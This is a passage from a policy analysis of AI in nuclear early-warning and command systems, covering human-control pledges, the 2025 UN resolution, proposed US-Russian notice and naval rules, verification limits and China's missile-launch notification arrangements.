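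The more useful warning is about staff using models to prepare advice. On 24 percent of the escalation questions in Jensen and colleagues' test, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asks a model for options during a crisis would probably ask only once and not see that a second try might have produced different advice.

### How AI could make a mistake less likely

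Software could have helped during several past alarms. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the raw satellite and radar data might have flagged the 1979 drill and the faulty chip of 1980 within seconds. Another could check each detection against the position of the sun, known space launches and the notices sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 1995, software that matched the Norwegian notice to what was on the radar screens might have gotten it to the crews. Machine translation would have shortened the hotline exchanges of 1967.

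If AI cut the average time needed to explain a false alarm from three minutes to one, the share still unexplained after five minutes would fall from 19 percent to under 1 percent, according to Barrett and colleagues' formula. Officers using the old equipment would need ten more minutes to achieve the same result. This estimate assumes that the software explains alarms correctly and that leaders do not respond to its speed by allowing less time.

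The safest arrangement would probably be to use AI to cast doubt on an alarm but not to confirm one. If a program detected a sensor fault, it could signal officers to wait, but officers would not treat its failure to find a fault as evidence of an attack. Commanders would object that an enemy might cause the program to classify a real attack as a false alarm. That risk would be harder to accept in a country that relies heavily on land-based missiles, as Russia does.

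### Short decision times and the demand for automation

AI is appealing in nuclear warning systems largely because officers and leaders have only minutes to assess a possible attack and decide how to respond, so a program that saves even one minute is valuable. But the program is hardest to question when its output matters most, because checking it would use up the time it saved. A government that believes its rival can decide faster will also want to speed up its own procedures.

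De-alerting would weaken the demand for quick answers from AI. If missiles took a day to prepare for launch, officers could have people examine the raw data, call the other capital and wait to see whether any warheads exploded. They could still use AI, but they would not need to accept its answer within a minute. Moving submarines farther away would have a similar but smaller effect.

Longer decision times would not end military interest in AI, most of which concerns conventional war, or stop the search for mobile missiles. A government that fears this search will be less willing to take its missiles off alert. It could even cite better warning software as a reason to keep launch on warning, on the grounds that false alarms had become rare. The extra time from de-alerting would protect against errors that nobody had foreseen, including errors in the warning software.

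## AI commitments that could be added to the agreements

Lower alert levels would give people time to catch errors in warning software. Governments have so far offered an easier safeguard, a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises is part of a US-Russian agreement, and Russia has not made one in the same terms as the other major powers.

### Promises of human control

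In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. A French diplomat repeated this for all three at the United Nations in October 2025 (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month, Congress put a similar principle into section 1638 of the annual defense act. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes the provision as a call to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

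The phrases are similar but differ in what they cover. A president who ordered a launch because of a software error would still have kept the 2024 promise. The 2022 wording covers more, since "informing" a decision includes telling the president that an attack is under way. But it doesn't specify how much an officer has to do, and an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a program's conclusion is involved but has little control.

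The table compares these promises with the UN resolution of December 2025.

| Commitment | Made by | What people must control | Does it cover warning software? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision | Yes, though "involvement" is vague | Political |
| Statement of 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political |
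| Section 1638 | US Congress | Nuclear decisions | Unclear | American law, which Congress can change |
| Resolution 80/23 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Not binding |

### The UN vote and the reasons for it

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Mexico proposed the resolution, which was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

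The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi had also opposed it in the earlier committee vote (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

Washington, London and Paris opposed the demand even though they had already promised what it asked for. They jointly explained that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Their objection had some merit, because the preamble mentions these benefits only in connection with disarmament and leaves out software that might catch a false alarm. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that the nuclear powers also wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating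 expectations about their conduct. Both explanations could be true. China gave much the same reason as the three Western states, and Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems.

Governments friendlier to the resolution also criticized it. According to the machine transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. The Swiss delegate also thought its references to malfunction and intrusion confused general computer risks with those specific to AI. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected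 to turn their back".

The American objection to UN rules on AI is broader. In the same session, the United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier. It argued that trying to settle AI's future at the United Nations "would be a gross violation of national sovereignty". This objection does not rule out a US-Russian deal, because such a deal would create no global body and bind no company. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes rivalry and uneven commitments as the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

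### Russia's position and the talks before Shenzhen

Russia's position is harder to establish. Russia has promised human control in some form, but the UN resolution's preamble lists affirmations by China, the United States, Britain and France, with none from Russia, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". Most likely, Russian officials have spoken in general terms about who decides, but Moscow has made no formal pledge about AI like those of the other four.

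According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia argued at the UN that it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. This left room for talks in a smaller group. Russia may also be holding back as a bargaining tactic. NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) notes that Russia has tied further progress on nuclear risk reduction to a change in American support for Ukraine.

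Smaller talks reportedly took place in the weeks before the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that American, Chinese and Russian negotiators were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. They had set aside the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons to focus on subjects where they might agree (The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026)). According to Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), one source said the talks focused on AI's role in nuclear command and control, and others mentioned a possible joint statement against nuclear war. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) describes the aim as an agreement on controlling AI in the nuclear field. All three outlets rely on the Hong Kong newspaper for their accounts of the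 AI talks, so they don't corroborate one another.

Trump, Xi and Putin issued the statement against nuclear war but announced no measure on AI. None of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) mentions AI, though the last promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

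It is not clear why AI dropped out. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that on the same day, Trump promised other Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. That opposition may have contributed, although a pledge about launch orders would not restrict any AI company. Negotiators may also have run out of time. The promised dialogue could still cover AI.

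### Five possible additions

Most new commitments could be attached to agreements that Washington and Moscow already have.

| Addition | Where it could attach | Legal step | What each side would reveal | How the other side would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human-control pledge | Article 1 of the 1971 accidents agreement, on safeguards | Joint statement | Almost nothing | It probably would not |
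| Fail-safe reviews | The same article | Each government announces its own review | That it held one, and perhaps the questions it asked | No announcement; a careless review would look like a good one |
| Notice of AI failure | Articles 1 and 3 of the 1971 agreement, with messages sent through the centers | None if voluntary; exchange of letters to create a duty | That a false alarm happened and which kinds of forces reacted | Forces react visibly and no notice follows |
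| Rules for autonomous craft | The 1972 naval and 1989 military activities agreements | A protocol to each | How its craft behave near other forces | Video, radar tracks and crews' reports |
| De-alerting | No existing agreement | Parallel announcements, or a treaty if there are to be inspections | Readiness of missiles, or areas where submarines patrol | Satellites can see some steps; most need inspectors |

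The easiest pledge to negotiate would repeat the 2024 US-China sentence with Russia added, but it would also achieve the least, because there is little sign that any of the three governments wants a machine to order a launch. A more useful pledge would take the 2022 wording and define "involvement" at the warning stage. For example, before anyone tells a leader that an attack is under way, an officer would have to examine sensor data that had not been processed by the software that produced the warning. This would guard against a shared fault making two detectors appear to confirm each other.

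Washington and Moscow could issue the pledge as a statement of how they understand Article 1, without approval from either legislature. China is not a party to the 1971 agreement and would need to make a parallel statement. Russia might resist the word "executing", because it would invite questions about Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system. A pledge limited to warning and decision would avoid those questions but would not cover the system that most worries outsiders. NTI also proposed a channel for senior officials to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The channel could be more valuable than the pledge, because officials could ask each other what "control" means in practice.

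A state can conduct a fail-safe review without an agreement. NTI (2026) describes it as a periodic, comprehensive effort to find vulnerabilities in the state's own nuclear systems and strengthen safeguards against unintended use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. On 9 and 10 November 2026, former American officials and NTI staff met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing for their third dialogue on the subject. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, led the American side, and the Grandview Institution in Beijing and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network were partners. The participants worked on principles for such reviews and compared views on the risks AI might add. They attended in a personal capacity, so the meeting did not commit either government.

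The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) has recommended including AI in reviews of the American arsenal and setting criteria for when humans must be in the loop. Reviewers could check whether the programs that interpret satellite and radar data were trained on the same simulations, and whether crews can still do their jobs with the software switched off. They could also insert false reports into exercises and count how many officers catch them. If nine in ten officers accepted a false report because the software rated it 99 percent certain, the promise of human control would offer little protection, and the government would have learned this without telling anyone else. The other side could not judge the quality of the review, but a good review would make it safer.

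### A notice of AI failure

The third addition would commit each side to telling the other about a failure after it happened. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, on notice of dangerous events in warning systems, does not clearly cover errors in a side's own computers. Washington and Moscow could agree that it includes false reports from their own automated systems. Article 1, on safeguards, would be the basis for a follow-up message once technicians had fixed the fault.

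The notice could have these terms:

| Part | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| First trigger | An automated warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and the state raises the readiness of its nuclear forces or sends up military aircraft in response |
| Second trigger | Officers find signs that someone has tampered with warning software or its data, and the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
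| Deadline | Immediately. The latest time is 15 minutes after officers cancel the false alarm, or 24 hours after they find signs of tampering |
| Contents | Time of the event; kinds of forces that reacted; when they will return to normal; for tampering, a question to the other side if the sender wishes |
| Left out | The sensor, the software, the cause of the fault and the names of units |
| Follow-up | Within 30 days, a one-line message that the sender has corrected the fault or taken the system out of use |
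| Form | A numbered form in both languages, so that nobody has to translate it |

The first trigger depends on what the forces do because requiring notice of every smaller error would produce too many notices. Between 1977 and 1983, notice of every NORAD conference about a possible launch would have meant roughly one to five messages a week and would have let Moscow study the American system's weaknesses. The narrower trigger would have covered the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when crews prepared aircraft or took off. It would not have covered the alarm of May 1980, on which nobody acted, and probably not Petrov's in 1983. Neither alarm would have given the other side any visible activity to misread.

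Either government could start sending such notices now, because the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers can already carry voluntary messages. *Protocol I to the Agreement* (1987) keeps these messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The arrangement for cyber notices is a precedent for adding a new kind of incident. The protocol's list of required messages does not include warning-system notices under Article 3. To require such notices, the two governments would have to exchange letters that set out their reading of Article 3 and add the notices to the list. Leaders could still use the hotline, but a message sent through the centers goes straight to the Russian Defense Ministry, whose officers would probably be the first to notice unusual American activity.

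The following test assumes that an American program mistakes sunlight on clouds for five missiles launched from Russia. The times are invented but fit the usual estimates for an ICBM attack.

| Minute | In the United States | In Russia |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The program reports five missiles | Nothing unusual |
| 3 | Officers begin an emergency call | Nothing visible |
| 5 | Command aircraft take off so that they can relay orders if headquarters are destroyed | Nothing visible yet |
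| 7 | The president is on the call | Monitors detect the aircraft and heavy radio traffic, and do not know the cause |
| 12 | Radars find no missiles | Officers discuss whether to raise readiness |
| 14 | Officers cancel the alarm and fill in the form | Discussion continues |
| 16 | The American center sends the form | The form reaches the Defense Ministry |
| 18 | The aircraft turn back | Duty officers have passed the message to the warning force and the General Staff |

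The notice comes too late to help the American president decide, but it helps prevent the second stage of the accident, in which Russian commanders respond to American preparations, and Americans detect that response and take it as confirmation of the original alarm. Russian officers would still have no explanation for 11 minutes, but without the notice they might wait for hours, or until somebody in Washington thought to call.

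An earlier message, sent when the aircraft took off, would save most of those minutes. But it would reveal to the suspected attacker that the United States was uncertain, and no military is likely to accept a duty to reveal that. A president could still choose to send such a message over the hotline. Leaders would find this easier if the false attack appeared to come from a third country.

A government preparing an attack might use the form to explain away its preparations. The form's stated time for returning to normal provides a partial check, because the other side can watch whether the aircraft land. If more take off instead, the deception has failed, and the recipient has lost a few minutes at most. Russian commanders would be right to stay vigilant if the form were their only reassurance.

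Such notices would probably be rare, perhaps a few in a decade, and officers forget procedures they never use, so the centers would need to include the form, clearly marked, in any practice messages they exchange.

Notice of tampering is harder to require than notice of false alarms, because a security service that finds an intruder in a network often prefers to watch quietly and learn what the intruder wants. A notice would reveal the discovery, possibly to the government responsible for the intrusion. Article 3 arguably already requires notice of serious cases, but officials could easily decide that a case created no risk of nuclear war. The two governments would do better to begin with false alarms and leave notice of tampering voluntary.

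### Rules for autonomous craft

Uncrewed ships and aircraft can cause a different kind of AI accident. The 1972 naval agreement leaves out drones and defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, so an uncrewed patrol boat would come under its rules only if it counted as a naval auxiliary. The 1989 agreement covers drones but has few rules that would apply to them.

A protocol to the 1972 agreement, like the one added in 1973, could bring uncrewed craft under the existing duties to keep clear and avoid simulated attacks. A craft that steers itself would need some additional rules:

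- it broadcasts a signal that identifies it as an uncrewed military craft and names its owner;
- a person who can order it to turn away answers on an agreed radio frequency;
- if it loses contact with that person, it moves away from other ships and aircraft by a route agreed in advance;
- its owner answers for what it does, whether the cause was an order or a software fault.

An American boat might be shadowing a Russian frigate at night when the boat's software classifies the frigate's change of course as an attempt to escape and steers across the frigate's bow. Under these rules, the frigate's captain would know that an American officer might not have chosen the maneuver, and would have someone to call to stop it. If nobody answered, the captain would have a clear violation to report. Without the rules, the captain would have to guess whether the boat was faulty or attacking, perhaps with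 a minute before a collision.

The rule on ownership avoids an argument that no investigator could settle, since the side with the software could always blame a fault. It also gives that side a reason to test its craft properly. Navies might object to the identifying signal because some uncrewed craft are meant to watch others unseen. The protocol could require the signal only within a set distance of the other side's ships and leave out underwater craft, as the 1972 agreement leaves out submarines following each other.

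A naval protocol would be easier to agree on than limits on autonomous weapons, because it would leave both countries free to build whatever craft they liked. It would also give each navy some protection for its crews and expensive machines. In November 2026, governments at UN talks on autonomous weapons committed to developing regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the result (AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American opposition also contributed, and that the agreement left open whether the measures would be legally binding. Two years earlier, Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on such weapons because it pursued "an unacceptable goal for us", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation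 of the Russian Federation* (2024).

### Can anyone verify a promise about software?

To verify that a warning system keeps humans in control, inspectors would need to examine the program, confirm that the version they saw is the one in use, and find out how officers treat its output. Each step is difficult. A trained model consists largely of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them how it will respond to a new kind of event. Technicians can replace the model minutes after the inspectors leave. Officers may also follow the rules during an inspection but defer to the system at other times.

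Cryptography could help with the second step. Each side could deposit a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal what the file contains. Inspectors could check a year later whether the program was the same, but they would still not know what it did, and the owner could run another program elsewhere. Militaries also update software often, so routine changes would soon make the fingerprint out of date.

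Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such problems can prevent an agreement even when both sides would benefit. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspection also reveals information that would help the other side in a war. If the least inspection that would catch cheating reveals more than a government can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both sides are sincere.

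Their argument applies well to warning software. An inspector who learned enough to confirm that Russia's software leaves the judgment to officers would probably also learn which launches it misses and what might fool it. American officials would have the same worry about a Russian inspector. This suggests that a treaty with inspections of nuclear software is unachievable, and that negotiators should look for commitments whose breach would be visible from outside. The false-alarm notice meets that test because satellites and radio monitors may already detect forces reacting. The rules for autonomous craft meet it better because the other side's crew is present when a breach occurs.

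A pledge of human control is easy to make, as critics can fairly point out, but it gives officials something to cite when a contractor or commander proposes to automate one more step. It also gives a foreign government grounds to ask about a suspicious program. Both benefits depend on wording that rules out something a military might want. The 2024 sentence on human control rules out very little. A rule that an officer must examine independent data would take time and money to follow, so adopting it would be a better sign that a government is serious. The US and Russian militaries could also demonstrate the procedure to each other in a joint drill on mock consoles, as their officers shared a watch in Colorado over the new year of 2000. The drill would prove that the procedure exists and that crews know it.

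Disputes over how to define AI are less serious than they look, because the failure notice covers every automated system. Mennesson and Harjani count systems trained on large datasets as AI and exclude those that follow pre-programmed rules, but a modern warning network may contain both. Covering both is also better policy, since a faulty chip or a drill tape loaded by mistake can alarm the other side as much as a machine-learning error. Negotiators would still have to define "human control" by describing what a person must do.

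Perry World House considers two further objections. The first is that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. It responds that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would stay relevant for years. This is persuasive for nuclear command, where a change can take a decade, but less so for drones, which both sides in Ukraine have modified within weeks. Rules about distance, signals and responsibility would stay relevant longer than rules about particular software. The second objection is that private companies build much of AI. Perry World House responds that because the technology is commercial, its standards and testing practices are partly public, and governments can refer to them without disclosing secret programs.

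### Why de-alerting is harder

A voluntary false-alarm notice, national fail-safe reviews and a naval protocol on uncrewed craft all look feasible with the existing agreements. Each helps the country that adopts it without requiring either side to weaken its forces. A shared pledge is probably the easiest commitment to obtain in the dialogue promised at Shenzhen, though it may be the narrow version.

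De-alerting would do more than any of these commitments to make human control real, because officers would have time to question the software. Both governments could pair a pledge of human control with keeping their submarines farther from each other's coasts. The extra minutes of warning would give people at least some time to use that control. The governments could make parallel announcements, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, without amending any existing agreement.

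These commitments are difficult because each side would have to give something up or reveal something. A failure notice would disclose an embarrassing event that is already over. Lower alert levels would limit what a country can do in a war, and would affect Russia more because it has more of its warheads on land. Proof that a submarine had stayed back would help the other navy find it, which is a clear example of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The two sides could make announcements without proof, but each military would then have to accept a real restriction on its own forces in return for one it could not verify.

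It would be unwise to make the smaller steps wait for de-alerting. If an agreement to report AI failures were tied to one on submarine patrols, it could stall, as the launch notices agreed in December 2000 did while they waited for the Moscow center. The two governments could announce the steps together but let each take effect separately. If they later disagreed about where their submarines were, duty officers in both capitals could still use the form for reporting AI failures.

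## China's agreements with Russia and the United States

Most of the arrangements described so far bind only the United States and Russia. China has one comparable agreement, a 2009 pact with Russia on notification of missile and space launches. With the United States, it has telephone lines, regular meetings and nonbinding memoranda, many of which it has suspended or ignored when relations were bad. The 2009 pact is a natural starting point for a US-Chinese agreement because China already gives Russia the kind of notice that the United States wants.

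### The 2009 launch agreement with Russia

Russian and Chinese defense officials signed the agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009, and it entered into force in December 2010. According to Alberque and colleagues, it covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers launched in certain directions. China reports launches to the west, northwest, north and northeast, and Russia reports launches to the east, northeast, south and southeast, so each country reports the missiles it fires roughly toward the other. The agreement also covers space rockets launched in any direction.

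| | US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | Russian-Chinese agreement, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | ICBMs and SLBMs | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km |
| Direction | Any | Roughly toward the other country |
| Space rockets | Not covered | Covered |
| Advance notice | At least 24 hours | Between 24 hours and 30 days |
| Notice stays valid for | 4 days | 14 days |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Date and time, category of rocket, launch area; impact area for missiles, direction for space rockets |
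| Launches at sea | Body of water or quadrant of an ocean | The same |
| Several launches within an hour | No special rule | One group notice or separate notices |
| Notice after launch | None | Within 48 hours |
| Launches a side may keep secret | None | Two missile launches a year |
| Duration | No end date | Until 16 December 2030 |

The 2009 agreement requires more than the 1988 one in several ways. Its lower threshold covers intermediate-range missiles, so Russia would have to notify Beijing of a long-range test of its Oreshnik missile toward China, though it probably does not have to notify Washington of any Oreshnik launch. The 2009 agreement also requires a message after a launch, so that warning officers do not keep waiting for a test that has already happened.

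The exemptions are its main weakness. Accounts differ on the first five years. Alberque and colleagues report that one secret launch was permitted, while on another reading the text sets no number and allows secrecy in "exceptional cases". Since then the limit has been two a year, which would allow each side 30 secret launches by December 2030. A government can use these to hide a new missile for a while, which probably made the agreement easier to sign. But a Russian officer who detects an unannounced Chinese missile cannot tell whether Beijing is using an exemption or something is wrong. Under the 1988 agreement, by contrast, any unannounced ICBM is a reason for concern.

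The two governments meet at least once a year to review the agreement. They keep all notices confidential, and outsiders don't know how many notices they have exchanged or how often either government has used its exemptions.

The defense ministers extended the agreement for ten years on 15 December 2020, a day before it was due to expire. *Agreement on missiles extended by 10 years* (Zhang, 2020) reported that the extension took effect on signing, but CGTN (2021) gives 1 December 2021. Both may be right, since the extension needed ratification and the two militaries could have applied it before then.

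The rule based on launch direction has become outdated because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth before it descends. Such a weapon could reach Russia even if China fired it in the opposite direction. The rule also excludes China's two recent tests over the Pacific, which flew away from Russia, so China probably had no duty to notify Russia of either.

### Why Russia asked and China agreed

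Russia wanted a missile launch notification agreement with China because it knew too little about China's missiles. Alberque and colleagues write that most Chinese ICBM tests go north or northeast, toward Russian territory. In April 2008, Vladimir Putin told President George W. Bush that the Russian foreign minister was working hard on a deal. When Russia ratified the agreement in 2010, its official aim was to prevent "possible unclear situations", according to Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification*.

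China was giving up more in its launch notification agreement with Russia. Li Daguang of China's National Defense University called missile launches "core state secrets rarely disclosed with other countries" (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification*) and took the agreement as a sign of a special relationship. Wang Baofu, another professor at the university, attributed it to "strategic trust" (Chinascope's *Strategic Partnership with Russia Has Reached a New High*).

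China and Russia had built some trust over the 15 years before they agreed to notify each other of missile launches. In 1994 they promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic missiles at each other. That year they also agreed on rules for dangerous military activities, under which each could declare an area of sea temporarily dangerous because of a missile test. They later reduced their forces along the border, opened a leaders' hotline in 1998 and added a line between defense ministries in 2008. Confidential launch notices were a modest step beyond these measures. They also gave China notice of Russian tests toward the east, the direction of Russia's test range in Kamchatka.

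Chinese state media took care to distinguish the agreement from US-Russian arms control, because it limited neither side's arsenal. That distinction should help Washington, since a US-Chinese launch agreement would not limit weapons either. The United States would find the no-first-use pledge much harder to copy. It has never made one, partly because its allies rely on the threat of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack.

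### Lines and memoranda with the United States

The American arrangements with China are more numerous than the Russian ones but require less.

| Year | Arrangement | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leaders' hotline | A direct link between the presidents | Of no use to officers who need to reach each other |
| 1998 | Maritime consultative agreement | A yearly meeting on safety at sea | No rules of conduct |
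| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between the defense ministries, with 48 hours' notice except in emergencies | Chinese officers need political approval |
| 2014 | Memorandum on air and sea encounters, extended in 2015 | Forbidden maneuvers, signals and emergency channels | Nonbinding, and China does not apply it in waters it claims |
| 2014 | Memorandum on major military activities | A framework for voluntary notices | Neither side has to announce anything |

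In 2012 the United States proposed safety rules based on the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. China objected that such an agreement implied a hostility that did not exist between the two countries. The following year President Xi Jinping proposed talks of his own, and after ten rounds the two militaries signed the 2014 memoranda. The memorandum on encounters, with its 2015 supplement on aircraft, resembles the 1972 agreement in content, so the label evidently mattered to China. But China refuses to apply the rules in parts of the South China Sea where it asserts sovereignty, which is where American patrols most need them.

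The defense line has worked at times, with senior officers using it in 2018 and China starting a call for the first time in 2019. Then relations worsened over Taiwan. China postponed one set of defense talks in 2020, and in 2021 it canceled a new working group on crisis communication and put off the maritime meetings. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cut off defense contacts. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, China's defense minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense. The Chinese defense ministry later said it refused because the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

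In November 2023, the Chinese and American presidents agreed to restore military contacts, and the crisis communication group met again in October 2024. Officials also discussed arms control in November 2023, but China declined to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). During 2026, the two governments talked quietly about China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China had conducted a small nuclear test in 2020, which Beijing denies. CNN reported that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026)).

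The Pentagon concluded in 2025 that China treats military contacts "as a tool to punish or reward the United States". The record supports this, though Washington has also used talks to show displeasure, breaking off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even then, American and Russian officers kept sending launch notices because their governments had separated that routine from political dialogue, but the United States and China have no such routine.

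A telephone link is also poorly suited to China's military, because someone has to answer the call and Chinese officers need the Communist Party's permission to talk to Americans. A written notice in an agreed format would arrive even if no one in Beijing felt authorized to discuss it.

### China's objections and American complaints

Beijing blames American policy for nuclear risks. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control opposes "inciting confrontation and creating crises while calling for the reduction of nuclear risks". In this view, the best way to prevent a clash near Taiwan is for American forces to stay away, and rules for encounters between the two militaries don't address the cause.

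Chinese officials also fear that such rules would encourage American risk-taking. A destroyer captain who can count on Chinese ships keeping their distance can sail closer to the Chinese coast. The worry is reasonable for naval rules, because the danger of a collision may deter some patrols. It hardly applies to launch notices, because advance notice of a Chinese missile test would not let an American crew safely do anything bolder.

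Openness about nuclear forces is a greater military risk for China than for the United States, which has many more warheads and submarines. The Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang has described China's deterrent as one based on uncertainty. An attacker who doesn't know how many missiles China has, or where they are, cannot be confident of destroying them all. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces have to survive an attack before they can respond.

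Wu has also argued that a conventional war between the two countries would be very unlikely to turn nuclear by accident, in part because China's command system is highly centralized and prioritizes preventing unauthorized launches. Officials who accept this will see less need for the safeguards that Washington proposes.

A launch notice would reveal much less than Wu's argument might suggest, because it gives the time and place of a test but not the locations of other, hidden missiles. American satellites would detect the launch anyway. A longer warning, however, would give American ships and aircraft time to get into position to record the missile's signals and watch its warhead come down. A ship moving at 20 knots covers about 890 kilometers in 24 hours but only 74 in two. Alberque and colleagues think that fear of such monitoring may help explain China's reluctance. A Global Times editorial,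 republished by People's Daily Online as *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), cites unnamed analysts who see the request for longer notice as an attempt to probe military secrets. The worry is genuine, but China already gives up some secrecy by publishing hazard warnings for ships and aircraft before many launches.

American officials mainly complain that they don't know where China's buildup will end. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that Beijing had "massively expanded its nuclear arsenal" and might reach parity within four or five years (*US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). That forecast looks too high. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, put the growth at about 400 warheads in six years, or some 67 a year. To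 match the roughly 1,670 deployed US warheads, China would have to add more than 200 a year for five years.

Yeaw's underlying complaint is still fair, because when a government triples its arsenal without stating a goal, others will plan for the worst. China's larger arsenal also weakens its case for secrecy, because 620 warheads are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than 200.

### The Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026

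China usually tests its long-range missiles over its own territory. On 25 September 2024 it fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such launch into international waters since 1980 (Kuramitsu 2024, *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*). On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile into the South Pacific, the first time China had launched a submarine missile into international waters.

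The table gives the notice that Rodgers and colleagues report. It also includes New Zealand's 2026 confirmation, which comes from nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*.

| | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Land-based, probably a DF-31 | Submarine-launched, a JL-2 or JL-3 |
| Distance flown | More than 11,000 km | About 7,300 km |
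| Notice to the United States | Less than 24 hours | A few hours |
| Notice to Japan | Less than 24 hours | A few hours |
| Notice to Australia | Less than 24 hours | About 23 hours |
| Notice to New Zealand | Less than 24 hours | Confirmed, length not given |
| Notice to France | Less than 24 hours | Not reported |

In 2024 French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it about China's missile launch. The missile launched in 2026 probably flew over part of the Philippines. Navigation warnings suggest that China had also considered launching a missile that day from the Bohai Sea, in the north, which would have flown over Japan. Rodgers and colleagues could not establish why only the southern launch took place.

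The State Department complained in July that the notice was too short and lacked key details. In August Victoria Nibarger, an American official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the countries China notified had received "only two hours' notice at best" (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026)). If Australia had 23 hours' notice, that claim was wrong about at least one of those countries.

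China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that the notice was a goodwill gesture and that China was not bound by the voluntary code the Americans had cited. Li added that China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states (China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026)). This figure makes sense only if it leaves out tests over Chinese territory. The Pentagon reported that in 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles of all kinds than the rest of the world combined.

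The Global Times editorial argued more persuasively that the strict notices Washington holds up as a standard are mostly a bilateral arrangement with Russia. Such notices do not inform people under a missile's flight path, and the editorial recalled that an American submarine missile test off California in 2015 had alarmed people who did not know what they were seeing.

A few hours' notice of a test is much better than none for preventing a mistaken war. The larger problem is that China decides each time whom to tell, how early and in what detail. If it sends no notice before the next test, American officers will not know whether the omission means anything.

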